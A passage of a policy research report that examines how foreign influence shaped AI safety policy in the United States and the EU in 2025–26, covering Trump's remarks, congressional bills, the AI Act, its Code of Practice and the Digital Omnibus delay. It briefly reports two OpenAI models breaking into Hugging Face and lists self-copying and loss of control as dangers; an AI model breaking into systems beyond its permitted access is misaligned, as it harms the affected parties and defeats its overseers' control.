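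Bessent's part in this helps explain his attack on Sanders, which was mainly an objection to who was giving the advice. Within about five weeks of the attack, he had helped to win a safety measure that some of his own colleagues opposed. He had told Sanders that the United States should set the standard, and the order was a step towards having one.

### Trump on superintelligence

Trump's remarks about AI risk varied a good deal during 2026, depending on whose company he was in. On the flight home from Beijing in May, he said that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. When reporters asked what kind, he said he meant the standard ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The same article notes that American officials had said before the trip that the US would raise its concerns about AI. This suggests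 that concern about AI spread from Washington to Beijing at least as much as in the other direction.

In September the warnings came from Americans, and Trump dismissed them. He said he had no concerns about extinction in a week when laboratory staff, members of Congress and the European Union all called for limits (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). A few days later he wrote that a "sick conspiracy" was behind the warnings and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the same post, quoted in The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026), he also wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins." TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* presents his remarks as an answer to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had again asked for a slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails. On 21 September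 Trump told people robots would not be attacking them any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

Xi was in Washington three days later and told Trump that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI (Human Events, *Xi tells Trump US, China should 'strengthen cooperation' on AI*, 2026). Both presidents had rebuffed the calls from American technology companies to slow down, according to an Al Jazeera article republished as *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

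Republicans lost badly in the midterm elections on 3 November, after opposition to data centres had grown during the campaign. Trump first responded by praising the "riches" that AI would bring (Porter, 2026, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*). Two weeks later he met Xi again in Shenzhen. On his return he told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence, "It may be too super" (both quoted by jacquesthibs).

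Xi may have persuaded Trump to soften his position. Trump made his November remarks the day after meeting Xi, but he had not softened right after the summer's AI incidents or the election defeat. He had also spoken of guardrails straight after the meeting in May.

But the effect of the May meeting had worn off by September, when Trump was calling the whole subject a hoax. If Xi had persuaded him, he would have kept some of the concern when answering his American critics. A simpler explanation is that Trump talks about guardrails when describing what he has achieved with Xi, and about winning when describing what he wants at home. He particularly needed an achievement in November. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, reported that he had little else to show for the trip. Reuters reported that Bessent, even as he praised the understanding on military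 AI, told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The meetings with Xi have therefore changed Trump's statements for only a few days at a time, though they may have changed what he is willing to sign with China. There is no sign so far that they have changed what he will accept from Congress.

### The bills in Congress

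The Chinese scientists were useful to members of Congress in one obvious way. Anyone who proposes to restrict American AI companies has to answer the question Krueger keeps hearing, and a Chinese offer to accept the same restrictions would be a very good answer. Sponsors of stricter bills need that answer more, because a company can publish a safety plan without losing ground to a Chinese competitor, but it will fall behind if it stops developing its best models and the competitor doesn't.

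The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal AI department. Sanders had asked for a treaty on the subject in May, so he evidently thinks China would eventually have to be included. But by Reason's account, the bill's prohibitions would apply to Americans whatever China did.

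Sanders has used Chinese willingness to talk as an argument in his reply to Bessent and in the statement of 11 May. The argument had become harder to make by the time he introduced the bill, because Beijing had just dismissed the American appeals for a slower pace. He could still point only to the willingness of Xue, Zeng and the other Chinese scientists who had signed the superintelligence statement.

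The more moderate bills show even less foreign influence. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. Transformer traced its main provisions to laws in American states. Its transparency rules resembled those of California and New York, and its section on independent audits went further than a bill Illinois had recently passed. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and made it responsible for licensing the auditors. The most disputed clause would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and foreigners had no stake in that dispute.

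By early December Congress had three major proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Nearest visible source |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | The June draft and the state laws behind it |
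| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released | American licensing of drugs and other dangerous products |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Appeals from American AI companies and their staff |

The last column is inferred from the content of the bills, and similar content can have several sources. Still, Schiff is very unlikely to have taken the idea of requiring a regulator's approval before release from the European Union's AI Act. That is the foreign law American legislators know best, but it has no such requirement for general-purpose models. The idea of limiting the pace of development is close to *Pacing the Frontier*, which was addressed to the American government and had about 1,337 signatures when Clark wrote about it.

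One bill roughly matches what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed in the spring to bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon had already adopted that principle in 2022, so she also had an American source for it.

By June the House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected China of encouraging opposition to data centres and had asked the White House to investigate. A legislator who cited a Chinese scientist in support of a safety bill would have had to take that suspicion into account.

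### Is foreign support only cover?

A sceptic can explain nearly everything described so far without foreign influence. Mythos alarmed the security agencies, companies warned about their own products, and voters turned against data centres. In a survey that Transformer cited, only 26% of Americans supported building more of them, the lowest figure among 15 large economies. On this view, politicians responded to these pressures and quoted foreigners who agreed with them because it was convenient, as Sanders did with Xue and Trump did with Xi.

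The sceptic is right about the motives, but Putnam would reply that convenient arguments still have effects. Carter's promise at Bonn gave officials who already wanted higher oil prices an argument that their opponents found hard to answer.

Foreign support works only if it reaches undecided people who respect its source. The Sanders panel mostly reached people who were already sympathetic, and its most newsworthy guests came from the country that undecided people trust least. A papal encyclical has a better chance of persuading many of them, though it has had no visible effect on votes in Congress so far.

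The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen may provide better political cover because it has Trump's backing as well as Xi's. In June several American groups, for their own reasons, asked congressional leaders to use the annual defence bill to require human involvement in autonomous weapons. They can now tell a hesitant Republican that the president has accepted the principle. A Pentagon official who objects to an autonomous weapon can tell a superior the same thing. If they use this argument and the provision passes by a few votes, foreign influence will have mattered in the way Putnam described, even though everyone acted for domestic reasons.

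### The five tests

| Step | Idea from abroad first? | Reached people with power? | Did they use it? | Did policy change? | Would domestic causes have sufficed? | Foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders panel, April 2026 | In part | One senator and congressional staff | Yes, by Sanders | No | For his views, yes | Clear, on his arguments |
| Paris, Action Plan and New Delhi, 2025–26 | Yes, the summit texts | Yes | Refused, or signed when harmless | No | Yes | Not shown |
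| Executive order, June 2026 | No | Does not apply | No trace | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Trump's remarks, May and November 2026 | Unclear | Yes, through Xi | Yes, after each meeting | Talks with China, but no rule at home | Not for the timing | Likely, on words |
| Bills in Congress, 2026 | Some of the warnings | Yes | By Sanders | No law yet | Yes | Slight |

On this evidence, foreign influence has changed what a few people in Washington say about AI risk but has not yet changed a domestic rule. The June order, the one measure that changed how the government deals with frontier models, shows the fewest signs of foreign influence. Domestic causes were also enough to explain Beijing's strongest measure. But Chinese officials freely copied the form of their weaker measures from abroad, while Washington had little reason to do so because most of the leading companies, the incidents and the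 loudest warnings were American.

Risse's prediction holds up fairly well. Xue and Zeng needed only an invitation and a video link to address an audience in the Capitol, something Americans could not have done in the Brezhnev-era Kremlin. But they lacked a partner outside the left. The coalition that defended the ABM Treaty included Sam Nunn, a defence hawk whom opponents could not credibly accuse of serving Moscow. Sanders has no Republican hawk supporting him on cooperation with China. It is early to call this a failure, since American opponents of nuclear testing waited six years between their first House vote and the 1992 law.

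## Has foreign influence changed AI policy in Brussels?

The European Union has the world's most demanding AI law but few of the companies that build the most capable models. The law's heaviest duties for those models therefore fall mostly on American companies, which have lobbied to reduce them, lately with their government's help. Scientists and campaigners from outside Europe have also lobbied, usually for stricter rules, so we have to ask about each side's influence separately.

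After the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council of national ministers each amend it, and the three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings. They may therefore add an idea from abroad at one stage and remove it at the next.

### A tier for the largest models

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate systems by their intended purpose, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains. Software for sorting job applications, for example, would count as high-risk. But a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, has no single purpose to classify, because it can sort job applications, write poems or help a hacker.

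The Future of Life Institute, which has staff in Brussels, asked the EU to close this gap in 2021. By December 2022 ministers had agreed to put some duties on general-purpose systems, in a text that officials had drafted before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied to the letter in April. They disagreed with some of its more alarming statements but accepted its core message and promised rules tailored to "foundation models", then the usual term for large general-purpose models.

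Legislators rarely acknowledge a foreign appeal so directly. But it may not have changed their plans, since the Parliament's two lead negotiators had circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI earlier in March.

American companies argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Big Tech, the German open-source group LAION and French President Emmanuel Macron among those who influenced the AI Act. Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French start-up Mistral.

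The most effective opposition to rules for foundation models was European. At a meeting of a Council technical committee on 9 November 2023, several governments objected to any such rules. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account, describes this as a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. This pressure was not purely European, because an American investment firm, Lightspeed, had led Mistral's first funding round that June. But Mistral had obvious reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

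The three governments then wrote a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under their proposal, developers would publish technical information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. On 28 November, AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern. Critics of the paper said a code without outside checks or penalties would be little more than a declaration of good intentions. Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the Commission proposed a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall. The negotiators reached a deal in December.

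Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that this is the most concrete of several ways to identify such a model.

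President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also used training compute to decide which models developers had to report, but its threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the EU's stricter tier. The order may have helped the EU's negotiators settle on this measure, although they were discussing a tier for more powerful models before it appeared.

The Act's list of dangers has a clearer foreign origin. In July 2023 American AI companies promised the White House that they would test for several dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A very similar list appears in the code of conduct that the G7 countries published that October under their Hiroshima process, and in recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. The recital says that "international approaches" identified these dangers.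 It also adds loss of control, which it describes as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

This is close to conclusive evidence of foreign influence, because the order of events fits, the wording matches and the law names the kind of source it came from. But the EU, France, Germany and Italy all took part in the Hiroshima process, so they helped write the text they later borrowed. The three governments had also cited the Hiroshima principles in their case for self-regulation, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, so both sides in the European argument used the same international document.

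| Feature of the final rules | Nearest visible source |
|---|---|
| Duties for models as well as their uses | The European Parliament, with support from scientists and campaigners |
| The list of catastrophic dangers | American companies' promises to the White House, by way of the G7 |
| A limit based on computing power | Biden's executive order, perhaps |
| Codes of practice as a way to comply | The French, German and Italian paper |
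| Lighter duties for open-source models | The same governments, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and LAION |

The limit also made the deal easier for those governments to accept. *Taxonomy to Regulation* notes that the limit would cover only the most advanced models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would avoid the strictest duties, at least at first.

The EU would probably have written some rules for general-purpose models without foreign advice, because ChatGPT had suddenly become popular and the EU has long regulated product safety. But these two factors do not explain why the rules cover models that copy themselves. Foreign influence therefore clearly affected the content of the systemic-risk tier, but it is unclear whether it affected the decision to regulate these models at all.

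### Who wrote the Code of Practice?

The Act required providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but left the details to a code of practice. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the law, while others must show this in another way. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part.

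Yoshua Bengio, who was born in Paris but works in Montreal, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk while also leading the International AI Safety Report. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, worked at Cambridge. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain was a vice-chair of the group on company governance, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped with transparency. Europeans led much of the work too. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

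Under the safety and security chapter, companies must examine four dangers in every model with systemic risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, and it must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

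This was unusually good access for foreign experts. Bengio and his colleagues wrote the drafts, while IDAIS scientists could only hand their statement to officials. Nobody has published a record of who proposed which sentence, so we can't identify Bengio's own contribution. The drafters also had to follow a law that already mentioned these dangers. They could build on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and they made such frameworks a way to meet a legal duty.

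The treatment of other risks suggests that the experts had influence. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters made it optional to assess some dangers to fundamental rights and democracy, but kept assessment of the four dangers compulsory. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped to shape the Act feared the Commission was weakening the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The draft kept stronger rules on the dangers that worried international AI safety researchers than on some that worried these lawmakers. But this may be because companies had already accepted much of the work on catastrophic risk and fought harder against the other requirements.

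The American government objected to the Code as a whole. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to say they should not adopt it in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). The mission called the Code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) describes the rules at issue as stricter standards of transparency, risk reduction and copyright.

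Companies had been lobbying for longer. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded in a report that they had succeeded in weakening the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). In May an official at the AI Office told Kroet that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). If so, the companies kept negotiating over details while their government attacked the whole Code.

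The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May and published the Code on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* mentions the American letter, but also many other criticisms and an intense lobbying campaign. The letter may have added to the delay, but it did not stop the Code.

Most of the large American developers then signed. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose complaints had nearly blocked the rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed found no Chinese company among the signatories.

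Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). That accusation is too strong, since Meta was able to decline, but companies were under some pressure to sign because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

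### Stopping the clock

The EU next delayed a different part of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems. These cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, or built into products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The European Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

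Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's guide, gives these dates:

| Duties | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one official test environment for AI in each member country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
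| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The EU also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

American pressure was obvious. Vance criticised European regulation in Paris in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported that EU officials feared Trump might start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. In October the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Apple, Meta and Amazon, began a campaign to simplify all the EU's digital rules.

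European causes of the delay were just as visible. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, listed burdensome digital rules among the reasons Europe was falling behind economically in a report for the Commission. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that Airbus and Mistral had joined an open letter asking for a two-year delay. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were also late.

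| Period | American pressure | European pressure | The Commission's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | The Draghi report, already five months old | Denied that American pressure had led it to drop a planned law on AI liability |
| April–June 2025 | The letter against the Code | Poland promoted a pause; Czechia wanted two years | Did not rule out a delay |
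| July–September 2025 | Tariff threats and a trade deal | Companies' open letters; Draghi's call for a pause | Preferred the original timetable |
| October–November 2025 | The industry campaign; talks with the Trump administration | Denmark and Germany wanted one more year | Proposed the delay |

The two kinds of pressure grew together, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. The Commission's public position on delaying parts of the AI Act moved back and forth. In June, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said she did not "rule out" a postponement (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*). By late September she opposed a delay (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*), but eight weeks later the Commission proposed one.

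Officials have given different accounts, which can both be true. A senior EU official told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025) reports that, days later, a Commission spokesperson said the United States would not decide the EU's simplification agenda. The anonymous official's remark shows that the two sides discussed the Act, but not that the talks changed anything. The Commission would have denied yielding to foreign pressure whether or not it had.

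The question came up again in January 2026, at a parliamentary hearing that Andrews described in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who was helping lead the negotiations, said that many of the changes mirrored requests from American technology companies. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, replied that the Commission had listened to European businesses, and she called the Draghi report a driving force. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member, asked the Commission for records showing that its reasoning had originated internally, which could settle the question. Nikolay answered with arguments about legal certainty.

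The easiest reason to check is that standards were late. Virkkunen told Euronews that standards needed to be ready a year before the rules applied, and they were not (*EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, 2025). The Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules some months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, which gave companies more certainty.

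The choice of rules to delay also suggests European causes. The American government had attacked the Code for general-purpose models, and American companies build most of the models it covers. If American pressure had been the main cause of the Omnibus, we would expect it to loosen the rules for those models. But the EU left their developers' duties unchanged, kept 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement could begin, and gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own model. Smaller companies and manufacturers gained more. For example, the Omnibus removed machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules.

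Suppose general-purpose models had a 70% chance of relief if American pressure was decisive and a 20% chance if it was not. The absence of relief would then lower the probability that the pressure was decisive from 50% to about 27%. These numbers are illustrative. American companies also sell high-risk systems, so they too gained from the delay.

The Commission's proposal did not satisfy the US government. Five days after it was published, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went to Brussels and tied lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. He was attempting the kind of linkage Putnam described, and steelmakers were the domestic group it might have won over. The changes he sought mainly concerned rules for online platforms, and the Omnibus contained no matching concession on general-purpose models.

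The European causes would probably have been enough to produce the delay. Denmark and Germany, two governments with very different ideas about reform, both wanted another year, and companies could not show that they met standards that did not exist. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act or affected the length of the delay. American competition may also have influenced the decision without any request from Americans, because Draghi's fear of falling behind was largely a fear of that competition.

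Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly gained Brussels time. If she is right, the argument will resume before December 2027, and once the standards are ready, it would be much harder to attribute a second delay to their absence.

### Models that Brussels could not test

In April 2026, while the EU was negotiating the Omnibus, Anthropic gave a select group of mostly American companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos. The Commission tried for weeks to get access. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting it, while OpenAI was already giving European institutions its own model for cybersecurity work.

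European politicians mostly treated this as a question of dependence. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the Parliament, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, offered a less political explanation, saying that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers and that the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity" compared with Britain's institute. In the same month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access.

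Anthropic offered ENISA access in June, but on 12 June it announced that it had suspended access to its two most powerful models after a US Commerce Department order issued on national security grounds. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA lost its prospective access, while some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for less dependence on foreign technology, according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (Xinhua, 2026).

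On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine their providers. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. ENISA received Astra about a week after its release, whereas it received Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced it. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic specified which version of Mythos 5 ENISA had, and versions with different safeguards can produce different test results.

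Incidents involving American models also gave supporters of enforcement new arguments. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao's *EU AI regulation enters the stage of "substantive enforcement"* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

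By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, how they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that EU leaders were renewing their push for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned for strict enforcement. The incidents with American models gave Brussels urgent reasons to use its enforcement powers but did not cause the EU to create them, since it had scheduled them two years earlier.

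### From Brussels to California and New York

European rules may also have influenced American ones. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anderljung and Charlotte Siegmann examined how EU rules might spread when companies follow them everywhere or other governments copy them. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the Code does. Bommasani also links the Code to California's law, as a lead writer of the expert report that the state's legislators drew on. But both states used the American limit of 10²⁶ operations, and California's legislature had passed a bill requiring safety plans before the Code's first draft appeared, though the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Europe's most likely contribution was that developers already preparing such documents for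 Brussels could hardly tell the states that producing them was impossible.

### What lasted

The five tests give different results for foreigners who wanted stricter rules and those who wanted looser ones.

| Decision and foreign source | Idea from abroad first? | Reached people with power? | Did they use it? | Did policy change? | Would European causes have sufficed? | Foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
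| AI Act: scientists, campaigners and American texts | In part | Yes | Yes, in the law's wording | Yes, binding duties | For some duties, but hardly for the list of dangers | Clear, on content |
| AI Act: American companies | In part | Yes | Perhaps | The rules became weaker | Yes, given the three governments | Not shown separately |
| Code: experts from outside the EU | In part | Yes, they helped to write it | Yes | Yes | For a code, but perhaps not this one | Clear, on content |
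| Code: the US government | Yes | Yes | No trace | At most, a short delay | Yes | Slight at most |
| Omnibus: the US government and companies | Unclear | Yes | In talks, with unknown results | Yes, a delay | Probably | Possible, but secondary |

We expected from Risse's theory that foreign ideas would enter EU law slowly, change in negotiation and then last. The rules for general-purpose models fit this pattern well. The final law came three years after the Future of Life Institute's first request, and the French, German and Italian governments changed the rules considerably during that time. The rules then survived an American campaign against the Code and a revision of the Act. The theory fits the Code less well, because the AI Office let foreign experts take part in the drafting from the start.

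Brussels has gone further than Beijing or Washington in turning foreign warnings about catastrophic risk into enforceable duties. This was also easier for the EU, because the companies above the limit of 10²⁵ operations were American when negotiators chose it, so the strictest duties placed little burden on European companies. The EU was much more willing to delay the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers would have had to follow.

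## When does foreign influence strengthen the opponents of AI safety measures?

American pressure on the EU's Code of Practice achieved little, but foreign pressure can also help the side it is meant to defeat. Putnam expected this mainly when people see the source as an adversary, so the risk of backfiring should be greatest between the United States and China. American Compass (2026), a conservative group that favours tighter chip export controls, surveyed 1,000 Americans in May with the pollster YouGov and found that they saw China as a rival or adversary rather than a potential partner.

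### Foreign criticism and foreign approval

An experiment on women's rights shows most clearly how people react to an adversary's criticism. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016 and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read nothing. The other two read that a foreign spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. The two texts differed only in whether she spoke for the United States or the African Union.

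American criticism backfired. People who read it were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than those who read nothing to think women's rights in China were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. Criticism from the African Union, the neutral source, had no effect. This supports half of Putnam's prediction, because the adversary did worse than the neutral source, but the experiment did not include a close ally.

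The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride. At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the people, then repeated the question. This time, the difference between the American group and the control group almost disappeared. Respondents seem to have been defending their country more than the Communist Party, although some may have calmed down by the time they were asked again.

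If the same is true of AI, Western warnings should backfire less than Western criticism of human rights, because most of them are about companies, usually American ones. A Chinese reader has no need to defend China when Geoffrey Hinton criticises OpenAI. Dario Amodei's warnings about the Chinese Communist Party are more likely to backfire, and Chinese editors removed some of them when they translated his essay. But this is an inference from an experiment on another subject, which measured opinions only moments after people had read two sentences.

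Gruffydd-Jones also found that the Chinese authorities often publicise foreign criticism. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011, some of which had received little attention abroad. It concentrated on American criticism, especially when relations were tense, and barely reported criticism from neutral countries outside the West. Censors may therefore block a campaigner's unwelcome message, but they may also let it through because it is useful to them.

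Foreign approval has been studied mostly in connection with war. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, few leading American politicians spoke against it, but many Americans opposed it. *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion* (Hayes and Guardino, 2011) compared news coverage with opinion surveys from August 2002 to March 2003 and found that Democrats and independents, especially those who followed politics closely, responded to foreign officials' arguments against the war. Many of these officials came from friendly countries or international bodies. Hayes and Guardino's 2013 book, *Influence from Abroad*, mentions British, French and United Nations representatives.

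This was not an experiment, so people who already disliked the war may have paid more attention to the French. Allies can also provoke a backlash. In March 2003 the cafeterias of the House of Representatives renamed French fries "freedom fries". France's position encouraged some Democrats but irritated many Republicans, and the invasion went ahead.

In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. An international institution's endorsement raised support among people who valued the institution and among those who had no confidence in the president. The second group used the endorsement as a second opinion. In *Unpacking the Cues*, Grieco, Matsumura and Tago later asked Americans about a safe zone that the Trump administration might set up in Syria. They varied whether the UN or NATO backed the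 plan, and found that people's confidence in Trump mattered to how they responded.

Trump's supporters would probably not need a foreign endorsement to trust an AI agreement that he had signed. An endorsement might do more to reassure Democrats who suspect that he has given away too much or too little. A Democratic president would have a harder problem, because Republicans would need the most reassurance and many of them have little respect for the UN.

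### What Americans say when China is in the question

No published experiment seems to have compared support for an AI rule between people told that China will accept it and people told that China refuses or is ahead in AI. In the closest one, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) told about 2,000 American adults that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them a short news article.

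| Article | Person quoted | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little |
| The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement with more investment in military AI fell by 27% |
| The same risk, with an appeal to common humanity | Stephen Hawking | Little |

The American businessman's warning seemed to work and the British physicist's did not, but the articles also differed in content, so we can't tell whether the messenger made the difference. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how that idea affects people who have not already heard it. Respondents saw hardly any conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China, as the correlation between their answers to the two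 questions was only −0.05.

In more recent polls, people chose between safety and staying ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey by Change Research of 2,702 registered voters, a majority of whom preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters wanted careful development and two in ten wanted speed to stay ahead of countries like China.

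America's New Majority Project, which tests political messages, found more support for the China argument. A plurality of respondents considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger to Americans than rapid development at home. The group concluded that mentioning this threat can soften support for restrictions, though only a minority wanted rapid development. Pollsters on the other side have interests too. A coalition of artists and musicians who want protection from AI commissioned the survey in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

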